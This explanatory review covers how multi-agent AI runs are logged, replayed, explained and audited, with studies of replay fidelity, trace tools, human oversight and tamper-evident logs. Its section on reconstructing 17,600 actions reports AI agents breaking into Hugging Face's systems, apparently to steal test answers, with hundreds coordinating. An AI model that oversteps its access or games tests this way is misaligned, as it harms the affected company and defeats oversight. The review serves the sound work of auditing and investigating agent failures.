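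SymTrace is designed to keep everything before the change as it was. It restarts the system and intercepts each call to a model or tool, returning the recorded reply if the request matches the record and stopping if it doesn't. At the chosen step, it adds the advice and lets the real models and tools respond from then on.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failures from three agent frameworks. Without any advice, the same failure recurred in 80.8% of runs that continued from the failing step and 68.0% of runs that started over. The difference was largest when there were more recorded steps to reuse, but in 71% of cases SymTrace could reuse only two or three.

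For repairs, a monitor flagged a suspicious step and described the problem, and SymTrace used this description to write its advice. One such attempt repaired 20.2% of the failures. Starting over up to three times repaired 6.9%, and one intervention at a random step, without specific advice, repaired 3.7%. The random-step result shows that the restart alone doesn't explain the gain. It doesn't show whether the choice of step or the advice mattered more, because SymTrace's method changed both.

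Recorded replies can also misrepresent the state of outside data. If the record contains "refund issued", SymTrace can return that message without issuing a refund. An agent that later checks the payment database will find no record of the refund. Luan and colleagues note that their guarantee applies only if the developer resets, isolates or restores such data, and they did not exclude cases where this was a problem.

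### Hidden differences in a restored run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment or the restoration. They saved the environment at 24 points and checked that the restored copies matched the snapshots byte for byte.

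The restored runs still diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one, because the snapshots did not record how far the live run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. A computer usually draws random numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting number, the seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, while the restored run began again at the start, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched at both rates.

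Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and so always agreed. Rebuilding a state by repeating all the recorded steps, as ReplayRCA does, also worked in all 24 cases because it uses up the same random numbers.

The final grades did not change in any condition. The program retried failed calls until they succeeded, so it reached the same result through a different sequence of calls. A language model might react to a failed call by changing its plan or giving up, but this experiment did not test that.

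Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for similar problems in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They took 71 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4o and re-ran its recorded code without calling the model. A replay matched if it reproduced the printed outputs, the changes to the databases and the benchmark's verdict. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched, and 68 matched when Liu and Lu also reset the random numbers before every interaction.

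Most of this 26-run gap came from printed text about when login tokens expire. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, 66 runs matched with the recorded settings and 70 with the resets. The final state of one run remained unknown. The remaining gap of four runs was real, because the phone app's database contained different entries.

Two replays can pass all three checks and still differ. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. One reconstruction issued 20 different login tokens, and the other issued the same token every time. Their outputs, databases and verdicts all matched. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. The first token still worked in the reconstruction with 20 tokens, but the other reconstruction rejected it because the code had just cancelled its only token. The result of testing a correction that involves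 logging out could therefore depend on how the developer restored the run. The added code wasn't meant to repair the agent's task, so the study can't show how often such differences affect repairs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard to address these problems. Under it, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of an item in its history should continue the run from a restored state with and without that item, or use a method that such experiments have validated. They should also restore the run without edits and report how closely it agrees with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several replay methods, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, and found none that reported this agreement. They acknowledge that their own two measurements do not meet the standard either.

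Corrected and placebo runs start from the same restored state, so the difference between them is valid for that state even if the restoration missed something. Whether it also applies to the original run depends on how well the restored state matches the original one, so this check is still needed when there is a placebo.

### Replay with hosted models

Developers usually can't repeat a hosted model's output exactly. According to Shah, providers process varying numbers of requests together, and small rounding differences can change the output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same requests with the same seed, none of four repeated calls returned the same text, but all 34 calls returned the same text on a system they controlled. Shah therefore reports how often a replayed model repeats its original action.

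A developer can still test an explanation when the model is hosted. Recorded replies can reproduce the model's part of the run up to the change, whatever the provider does. The developer can then continue the run many times with the correction and many times with the placebo, and compare the success rates. In the refund case, the shop could conclude that supplying the current policy raises the chance of a correct refund from about 20% to about 80%. It still wouldn't know whether this customer would have received $60, because finding that out would require the same random choices as in the original run.

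More continuations make the estimate more precise. With five of each kind, the 95% margin around a difference of 60 points is very roughly 50 points either way. With 50 of each kind, it is about 16 points.

The developer also needs access to the same model. Providers withdraw models and sometimes update them without changing their names. Luan and colleagues recorded the name of the hosted model they used but could not confirm which version answered their requests. If the shop investigates a complaint after such a change, it can still get a valid comparison by running the correction and the placebo on the new model. But the result will show how the new system handles the case, which may differ from how the old one made its decision.

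## Whether logs and the tools built on them help people

To replay a faulty refund, a shop needs someone who can read the trace, guess which step went wrong and think of a correction to try. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about what people who build multi-agent systems need in order to understand them. Eight had technical jobs such as software development, and five had other roles such as design. All had built a multi-agent tool, or at least a prototype, for their daily work.

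The interviewees meant several things by "transparency". Many wanted it for debugging. One developer asked for what amounts to full traces, showing what information an agent has when it makes a decision, "because that's where some corruption could happen". Another interviewee meant open code and models, so that others could reproduce the results. Some wanted a product's limits to be stated, and those who worked under strict compliance rules wanted records that let an auditor trace an answer back to its data.

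Several interviewees thought that end users need a short account of what the system is for and how well it works, not the agents' messages. One thought it was too early to offer end users any transparency. Even builders struggled with the logs, and one complained that the agents "talk a lot". Naik and colleagues point out that different readers' needs can conflict, because the detail that helps a developer may confuse a user, and a summary written for users may omit what an auditor needs.

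One interviewee described a catch-22. They considered transparency crucial for long-term trust, but said that prospective adopters first want proof that the system works. Organisations therefore require transparency only after they have started to rely on the system. Another interviewee said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then the run that needs explaining is over, and it may be impossible to recover what its logs left out.

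Thirteen interviews can establish that these needs exist, but not how common they are. A large technology company probably also has more expertise and better infrastructure than most firms that use agents. The study interviewed no end users, so their reported preference for short summaries is partly the builders' guess. It recorded opinions about transparency but did not test whether any form of it helped.

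### How tools turn a trace into an explanation

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) is based on similar interviews with 12 practitioners, mostly developers. The tool reads the log while the system runs and draws a flowchart with a block for each agent, task and tool. The blocks light up in the order of events. Users can replay a finished run, comment on an output, or edit an agent's instructions and start again.

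After each task, a language model judges whether the output meets the requirements and answers yes, no or unsure. XAGEN scores these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5 and shows the average over past runs as a ring around the block. The judge's prompt contains the task description, the expected output, any feedback from experts and the agent's answer, but not the rest of the trace. In the refund example, the retriever's "Full refund within 30 days" looks like a good answer to a request for the refund rule. The judge would probably approve it and the steps that relied on it, so the flowchart would not show a problem.

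Wang and colleagues tested XAGEN with eight people from their own organisation, who tried to improve two deliberately flawed workflows, one that designed a webpage and one that wrote the related-work section of an academic paper. Each participant used XAGEN for one workflow, and raw logs with a commercial monitoring dashboard for the other. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. The study didn't measure how many faults they found or whether their corrections worked, so it shows that they felt they understood more, but not that they repaired the workflows better. One participant found the judge's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own", and some copied its comments into the agents' prompts, so any mistake in those comments could have ended up in the next version of the workflow.

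*AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, converts a finished trace into a knowledge graph, a diagram in which labelled arrows connect agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people. An arrow might record that an agent used a tool or that a task produced an output. The software numbers the lines of the trace and divides long traces into overlapping sections. A language model extracts a small graph from each section, and the software merges these graphs. Users can click on any item to see the lines that are supposed to support it.

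A separate program checks that the graph contains only permitted types of items and arrows, but these can still be wrong. For example, the language model might draw an arrow from "current policy" to the refund checker because the checker wrote that the amount agreed with current policy, even though the checker never received that policy. The arrow would still have a permitted type and a link to a real line. AgentGraph can also run new tests on prompts reconstructed from the trace, for example by changing a person's gender or race and comparing the responses. Wu and colleagues describe a demonstration but report no user study and no measure of how accurately the software extracts the graph.

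The Minimal Explanation Packet is a proposed format for storing an explanation with its evidence. For an agent, Chaduvula and colleagues include an account of the run, the underlying tool calls and observations, and the results of checks on the account. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) specifies more fields, including the options the agent rejected, any safety rules it triggered, and digital signatures. It suggests producing different views from one record, such as a plain-language summary for a customer and a signed record for an auditor.

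Raza and colleagues also propose a gate that a decision must pass before the system releases it. The gate checks the signatures and uses hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to detect changes to the record. It then checks that the agent's actions match its plan closely enough and that differences between demographic groups stay below a limit. If any check fails, the system alerts a person and reverses the decision. The $120 refund could pass all of these checks, because the agents followed their plan and the record is genuine. A hash can prove that the retriever opened this exact document but not that the document was still in force. Raza and colleagues haven't tested the packet or the gate in a working system.

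The method of Vineis and colleagues has been tested more thoroughly. At each step, a language model compares what the agent treats as settled with the evidence in its trace, and it must cite a passage of the trace for every judgment. A program then discards invalid citations and assigns one of eight labels. One label marks an agent that keeps searching after a tool has returned the answer.

The researchers ran this method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, and human annotators worked through 32 of them independently. The method's structured reports recovered 82% of the annotated requirements correctly, counting an entire entry as an error if it had one wrong label or citation. When the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had to fill in the whole report at once, it recovered 6%. The method was less accurate, at 64%, on traces from an outside agent that recorded its reasoning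 but few explicit tool calls.

### Trace rubrics and feature attribution

Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether checks on a trace explain failures better than feature-attribution methods such as SHAP, which the intensive-care study used. They gave GPT-5 traces from two benchmarks, without indicating which runs had succeeded, and had it record violations of six rules. The table gives the results for TAU-bench Airline, where agents handle airline customers' requests.

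| Violation | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions did not fit the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Agent did not notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% |
| Agent lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Agent used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |
| Agent chose an unsuitable tool | 26% | 29% |
| Agent did not keep to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |

Chaduvula and colleagues emphasise that agents lost track of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. That ratio corresponds to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With 19 failures and 31 successes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this extreme about 3% of the time for any one rule, and checking six rules made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference. The result is a reasonable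 lead for a developer, but it doesn't establish why any particular run failed.

Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because agents often recovered from it. A developer who sees this violation in a report may therefore spend time on an error that didn't affect the outcome.

The other benchmark, AssistantBench, can't support much of a conclusion because only 2 of its 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 found an unsuitable tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Even if tool choice were unrelated to success, there would be about a 29% chance of finding no unsuitable choice in either successful run.

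For the comparison with feature attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success on the airline tasks from the six violations, then used SHAP to rank the violations by their influence on the prediction. Actions that did not fit the goal had the most influence, followed by losing track of the task and using a tool incorrectly. They conclude that attribution can summarise many runs but, unlike a check of the trace, cannot locate the fault in a single run.

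SHAP could hardly have located a faulty step here, since its input for each run was six yes-or-no values with no record of the steps. The experiment also didn't compare GPT-5's findings with human labels or re-run any traces to see whether correcting a violation helped. So it gives good reason to look at the steps, but little evidence about how often these rubrics identify the faulty one.

### Finding bugs and checking answers

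Showing people only an agent's result leaves them with too little information. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only the visible output of its programs. The agent did not fully complete any of the tasks. Many different bugs can produce the same output, so people couldn't tell which one to fix.

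Better displays of the trace seem to help people debug. *AgentStepper* (2026) compared a debugger for coding agents with ordinary log files. The debugger shows each intermediate change an agent makes to the code, so developers can compare it with what the agent was supposed to do. In one task, three of the five people using the debugger found the bug, compared with one person in the control group. These groups are too small to estimate the benefit reliably. Scores on a separate test of how well people understood a run varied widely, and people who already knew language-model agents tended to do better.

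A controlled study in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also found an improvement. Participants understood a coding agent's runs and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace, which displays a run as a diagram that users can explore, than with conventional logs. Before building VibeTrace, the researchers interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who were wary of the agents' own summaries because these often describe actions without evidence that they happened. They also said that logs show isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, and leave people to work out the cause. VibeTrace therefore shows recorded actions, such as tool calls and code changes, and lets users restart the run from an earlier step with a correction.

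Researchers can score these tasks because they know the right answers, but they may not know them for an ordinary failed run. *DiLLS* (2026), which tested layered summaries of multi-agent runs, had no standard for deciding whether participants' diagnoses were correct, so it asked them to point to evidence for each failure. The sessions were too short for participants to try a repair. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets developers edit an earlier message and continue the run from there. They can test their own diagnosis this way, although a single successful retry may be luck.

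Unlike developers, people who use an agent's answer don't know whether there is an error to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, an assistant that operates a web browser. Its trace lists the planned steps, each action and the reason for it, with summaries and screenshots.

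In the first study, participants gave the assistant three tasks and could correct it along the way. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these failure rates are not typical. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One person trusted the log when it showed that the assistant had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

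The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run:

- A flowchart showed the process. Participants found the fewest errors with it and liked it least.
- A summary with citations linked the answer to its sources, with middling results.
- A specification compared the answer with the requirements of the task. Participants found the most errors with it and liked it best.

XAGEN's users preferred the flowchart, but they were repairing workflows and needed to know which agent did what. Someone checking the price of an annual pass instead needs to know whether the answer counts every family member. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the refund example, a flowchart would also show a retriever, a calculator, a checker and a writer working in a sensible order, which might reassure the shop that the amount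 was right.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that states the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. They report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. When participants failed to notice an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). A shop that adopted such an interface might check refunds faster but be more confident when it approves a wrong one.

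### Confidence in wrong decisions

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined misplaced confidence in a larger experiment. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, an error with no obvious sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

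Seeing more of the record wouldn't necessarily have helped the people who misread the evidence. In the refund case, an employee might see the date on last year's policy and assume that the shop had renewed it. Experienced people also take shortcuts. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This shortcut is tempting because the plan is usually near the top of the trace and much shorter than the actions.

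In an online experiment, Winikoff tested explanations of single decisions made by belief-desire-intention agents. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations (why the agent did one thing instead of another), and a third received none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

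People given contrastive explanations trusted the robot and the drone more than people given full explanations did. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for people given full explanations. But neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above that of the group without explanations, whose medians were 3.33 and 3.5. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

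People given contrastive explanations thought they understood the system better in only one scenario, and the experiment didn't test whether they actually did. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two, with no significant preference in the rest. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation fails when it addresses an alternative the reader never considered. One explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so it wouldn't help someone who only wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

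Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so lower trust counts against the full explanations. If a system makes mistakes, lower trust in it could be an improvement. The experiment didn't include faulty decisions, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people decide when to trust an agent.

### When a model explains the log

Several of these tools use a language model to explain the log to the user. The model may misreport the log, and the log may already contain a false reason given by an agent. Suppose the explanation wrongly states that the shop's retriever found this year's policy. An employee who follows a link to the trace will see last year's date and catch the mistake. Links help less when the explanation repeats an agent's false reason, because the trace contains that reason too.

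Vineis and colleagues measured how often such explanations misrepresent the trace. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite explained a trace directly, human evaluators judged 12 of 23 explanations unfaithful to it, compared with none of the 32 written from the structured reports. The evaluators also rated 16 of the 23 direct explanations complete enough, so an explanation can seem complete while getting the events wrong. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors, but both methods used the same model, and the difference between them is large.

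Vineis and colleagues then asked a second model, Muse Spark 1.2, to rate the same explanations. The table shows the share of favourable ratings.

| Quality | Direct explanation, human | Direct explanation, model | From structured report, human | From structured report, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Clear and well written | 57% | 48% | 94% | 100% |
| Good overall | 22% | 83% | 97% | 91% |

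The model rated the direct explanations far too highly overall. A company that used it to check explanations before showing them to customers would have approved most of those that failed the human evaluation. The model did better when it had to compare each explanation with the structured report of the same run, catching 14 of the 16 explanations that the human evaluation had found unfaithful to the trace, including those from a third method. It also rejected about 20 of the 70 that had passed the human evaluation, so people would still have to review its rejections.

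A model may be more useful for finding specific things in the log than for retelling the whole run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't mention to the user, such as an assumption it made because the instructions were incomplete. The monitor must also locate the supporting evidence so the user can check the choice without reading the entire log.

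Models' estimates of their own reliability are a poor guide to which explanations need checking. One builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed had shown users the models' confidence in each reply to help them decide how far to trust it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that such estimates can be badly wrong even for finished work. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, reviewed completed solutions to 100 programming tasks and on average gave them a 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded. Asking reviewers to find bugs in the work instead of verifying it reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

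## What deployed systems record, withhold and lose

The people in these studies always had a trace to read. A company has to choose to save one before the run, then keep it until someone complains. In a 2025 description of Anthropic's multi-agent research system, its engineers recalled users complaining that the agents missed obvious information. Until they added full tracing, the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had searched for the wrong thing, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. They also monitored how the agents made decisions and interacted, but didn't read individual conversations, to protect users' privacy.

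Common logging software makes a similar split. By default it records the structure of a run and leaves out most of the text.

### What the standard fields contain

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields that a span for an AI agent should have and the requirement level of each.

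| Information | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as invoking an agent or running a tool | Required |
| Type of error, if the operation failed | Required in that case |
| Agent's name, identifier and version | Required where they exist |
| Identifier of the conversation | Required when available |
| Model that responded; number of tokens in and out | Recommended |
| System instructions; messages the model received | Opt-in |

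The text of the model's responses is also opt-in, according to the software vendor OpenObserve. Unless the shop in the refund example had switched these fields on, its log would hold less than an output-only trace. It would show that the retriever, calculator, checker and writer ran in that order without errors, and which model each one used. It would not contain last year's policy or the checker's claim that the amount matched the current policy.

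The default fields can still rule some things out. If the current policy is 2,000 tokens long and the checker's input was 150 tokens, the checker can't have received the whole policy. The log also records an error type when a tool call fails, which is enough to show when an agent leaves the failure out of its report.

Privacy is one reason that recording prompts and responses is optional. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any software that captured them to let companies turn this off, because users may type in sensitive information. A refund request to a shop can easily contain a name, an address and part of a card number, so the shop has to weigh the risk of storing the text against the chance that it will later need to explain the refund.

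Records can also be incomplete when an agent runs on another company's servers. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, explains that version 1.41 of the conventions distinguishes calls to remote agents from calls to agents inside the same program. If the shop bought its policy search from an outside supplier, the shop's span would record the call and how long it took. The supplier's agent might have consulted five documents before answering, but the shop would learn this only if the supplier shared its records.

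Some products require more than the standard does. The tracing service Honeycomb, for example, requires a conversation identifier on every span and asks developers to give each agent a unique name. A shared identifier would have helped the mortgage lender whose four agents each kept a separate database, by showing which records belonged to the same mortgage application. The lender would still have needed the text to see what one agent passed to the next.

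OpenTelemetry marks its agent conventions as "Development", so the fields may change. A company that keeps logs for years may have to read several versions of the format.

### A fuller record for code reviews

Companies can log much more than this. Microsoft's *Implement transparency and explainability*, a training page for developers, describes a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose agents review computer code. Each finding includes the identity, role and task of the agent that made it, and a confidence figure. In the page's example, a security agent reports with a confidence of 0.87 that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. Its reasoning trace lists the lines it examined, the faulty code, the pattern that code matched and the published guidance on such flaws.

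A reviewer can look up the code and the guidance to confirm that the flaw is real. Microsoft presents such traces as verifiable evidence of how the agent reached its conclusion, but this check verifies only the conclusion. The agent might have flagged the line because a nearby comment called it unsafe, then filled in the other fields to match. Fabrikam can fix the flaw either way, but the difference would matter if the agent missed flaws in code without such comments.

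Fabrikam's orchestrator then merges the findings. In the sample code, if more than one agent reports findings about the same lines, the program adds a note that the agents "independently identified concerns", which should increase confidence. The program doesn't check whether they worked independently, or even whether they found the same problem. In the page's example, one agent reports the database flaw and another reports missing error handling. These are separate faults, and finding one is little evidence for the other. If the second agent had read the first one's report, the note would also be wrong about their independence. An auditor could discover this from the second agent's input, which Fabrikam's detailed audit trail includes.

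The log also stores the explanation that the developer saw and whether the developer accepted, rejected or changed each finding. If the combined report garbled a correct finding, an auditor can compare the two and see that the mistake happened during merging.

Fabrikam's contracts with its customers determine how long it keeps these logs, typically seven years for financial firms, apart from any period the law sets. It can't count on the model provider to keep a copy that long. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted what developers sent and received through its API after about 30 days, unless the law required it to keep the data. A customer who complained after three months would have had to rely on Fabrikam's log.

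### Reasoning that stays with the provider

A company that saves everything it receives from a model provider may still lack the agent's full chain of thought. OpenAI withheld this text from developers when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and later offered summaries. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning in early 2025, but the Claude 4 models that followed generally returned a summary. DeepSeek-R1 returns all of its reasoning, and a company that runs such an open-weight model on its own computers can save it all. Because providers have changed their practice from one model to the next, a log should record whether its reasoning text is the original or a summary.

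A summary is a second model's account of what the first model wrote. Suppose the lender's agent writes, "A manager expects a refusal, and the applicant's debts are high," and the summary reads, "The applicant's debts are high." Someone with only the summary can't tell whether the agent failed to mention the manager or the summariser left the remark out. They also can't check the original text for slips, such as when the model calculated a hypotenuse as 16 and then added 13.

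When the provider returns no reasoning, the lender has only the agent's messages and tool calls. It can still test for the manager's influence by running the application many times with and without the note, because this test needs only inputs and decisions. That comparison would be better evidence for explaining a particular refusal than the summary, and arguably better than the full reasoning.

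Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem if the provider feeds it back into the agent's next call, because the company's log then lacks part of that call's input. The argument that one step can affect another only through the recorded messages no longer holds for those two calls. It still holds between two agents that exchange only text.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from the records it could obtain.

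Hugging Face gave its first account of the incident on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company used language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and produced a timeline in hours, which would usually have taken days. Staff first tried models hosted by commercial providers, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Investigators may therefore be unable to use the best available tools on a log even when the log is readable.

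A fuller account followed on 27 July, in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or more than two and a half a minute. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that someone reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break. Brian Kuan, a logging-software developer quoted in the article, says that Hugging Face's write-up called reconstruction by hand impractical.

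Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which cuts the reading to roughly 13 working days at the same speed, provided the grouping hides nothing important.

The first disclosure called the material the "full attacker action log". According to the later summary, Hugging Face had retrieved only some of the agents' logs, from an outside machine the agents had used, and matched these with records from its own platform. Part of the material was encrypted, and the models deciphered most of it. The figure of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and nobody can tell from those logs alone how many are missing.

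The partial logs were also a poor guide to which agents had acted. The summary attributes the intrusion to "the agent". According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI and outside investigators later found in OpenAI's records that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

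Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test they were taking. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests, which fits that explanation. The inference is based on what the agents did, so it doesn't depend on whether they described their motives honestly.

The outside investigators also had access to the agents' reasoning. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze the records, because reading them on their own would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident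 they would have detected one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. A model that summarises a log this credulously presents an agent's stated reasons as findings, and a reader who sees only the summary may take them for the investigators' conclusions.

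When there are too many records to read in full, investigators can read a sample closely. Here they examined 30 agents' records and found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. If the sample was random, the share across the whole group is probably between 17% and 48%. That would mean the coordinator mattered to a good part of the group, but the sample can't explain what any agent outside it did.

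OpenAI, which held the most complete logs, also limited what the outside investigators could examine. The Indian Express reports that the company set the terms of the investigation, limited it to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months of the incident, but in less depth.

### Hash-chained logs

An outsider who does receive a log may suspect that the company has edited it. A hash chain makes this easier to detect, because changing even one character of a text changes its hash. The software stores a hash with every record and uses a hash function H to calculate it from that record and the previous hash:

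hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is the i-th record and h₀ is a fixed starting value. In the refund run, the retriever's record r₁ gives h₁. The calculator's record r₂ and h₁ together give h₂, and so on up to h₄ for the writer.

Suppose an employee changes "20 days" to "12 days" in the calculator's record to make the full refund look correct. Anyone who recalculates h₂ will get a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the employee replaces h₂ as well, h₃ will no longer match, because it depends on h₂. Moving a record to a different position also causes a mismatch.

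Kuan's free program, halo-record, keeps logs of this kind for AI agents. According to Help Net Security, a chain that a company holds itself proves that no record was altered, but not that every record was written. The company could delete an embarrassing day and recalculate the hashes, leaving a file with no visible break. It could do the same after editing a record, so the chain on its own protects only against tampering by people who can't recalculate the rest of the file.

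An outside witness that the company doesn't control solves this part of the problem by saving the number of records and the latest hash at regular intervals. If the witness noted "4 records, h₄" at noon, the first four records in any later version of the file must still produce h₄. If the company changes or deletes any of them, the result won't match the witness's copy. The company can still change records written after noon without detection until the witness saves the next hash.

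The witness can't detect a record that the software never wrote. If the checker's step had bypassed the logger, the shop would have had three records at noon, with a valid chain and a matching count. To find the gap, the shop would need a separate source that should agree with the log. It could compare its refund records with its bank's list of payments, much as Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with its own. This works for actions that leave evidence elsewhere, which a checker's approval usually doesn't.

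Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of what an agent sends to a tool, not the raw text. If the shop still has last year's policy, an auditor can recalculate the hash to confirm that it is the same document. Otherwise, nobody can recover the text from the hash or use the log to restore the run and try a correction.

Kuan expects insurers and new industry standards to create demand for such logs, though most current users are engineers and security researchers trying the program out. He plans to fund his work with a paid witness service, so he has a financial interest in that demand.

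### Authorship without a log

A company may have lost an agent's log, or someone may have copied the agent's text into an email that has no link to the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, which puts a statistical mark in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to make some choices slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but an auditor with all the keys can check which agent's key matches the pattern in the text.

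A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a key favours a different half of the vocabulary at each position, and the agent picks a favoured token 60% of the time. Other agents' text would match that key about 50% of the time. In a 100-token passage, the auditor would expect 60 matches if the agent wrote it and 50 if another agent did, and chance typically moves the count by 5. In 400 tokens, the expected counts are 240 and 200, and chance moves them by only about 10. Long passages are therefore much easier to attribute than short ones.

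The actual method gives each token j a score xⱼ(a) under agent a's key and averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σⱼ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. As the window moves through the text, the software places boundaries between authors where the leading agent's margin over the others shows a lasting change.

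Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations between four, five or six agents in three different arrangements. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that tried to identify which agent wrote unmarked text got at most 32% right. Older marking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from marking the text at all. The marks had no clear effect on how well an 8-billion-parameter model answered arithmetic and school mathematics questions.

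They also removed the agents' names from the failed runs in Who&When and asked a judge which agent was responsible. With no names, the judge was right in at most 4.2% of runs. With the names the method recovered, it was right in 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 33% to 54% with the original names. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a judge can hardly name an agent when the transcript contains no names, and guessing from a list of four agents would be right 25% of the time. The recovered names raised accuracy in finding the faulty step by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

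The method works only if the company can adjust how every agent's model picks its tokens, which providers of hosted models rarely allow. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the marks. Nian and colleagues did not test whether the method withstands deliberate attempts to remove or forge the marks.

Even perfect attribution would show only which agent wrote the words. In the refund case, the surviving text would be the letter to the customer, and every sentence would carry the writer's mark. The auditor would correctly conclude that the writer wrote, "We are refunding your $120 in full." The calculator produced the amount by applying a rule that the retriever had taken from last year's policy, and the checker approved it, but the letter would carry none of their marks because it contains none of their words.

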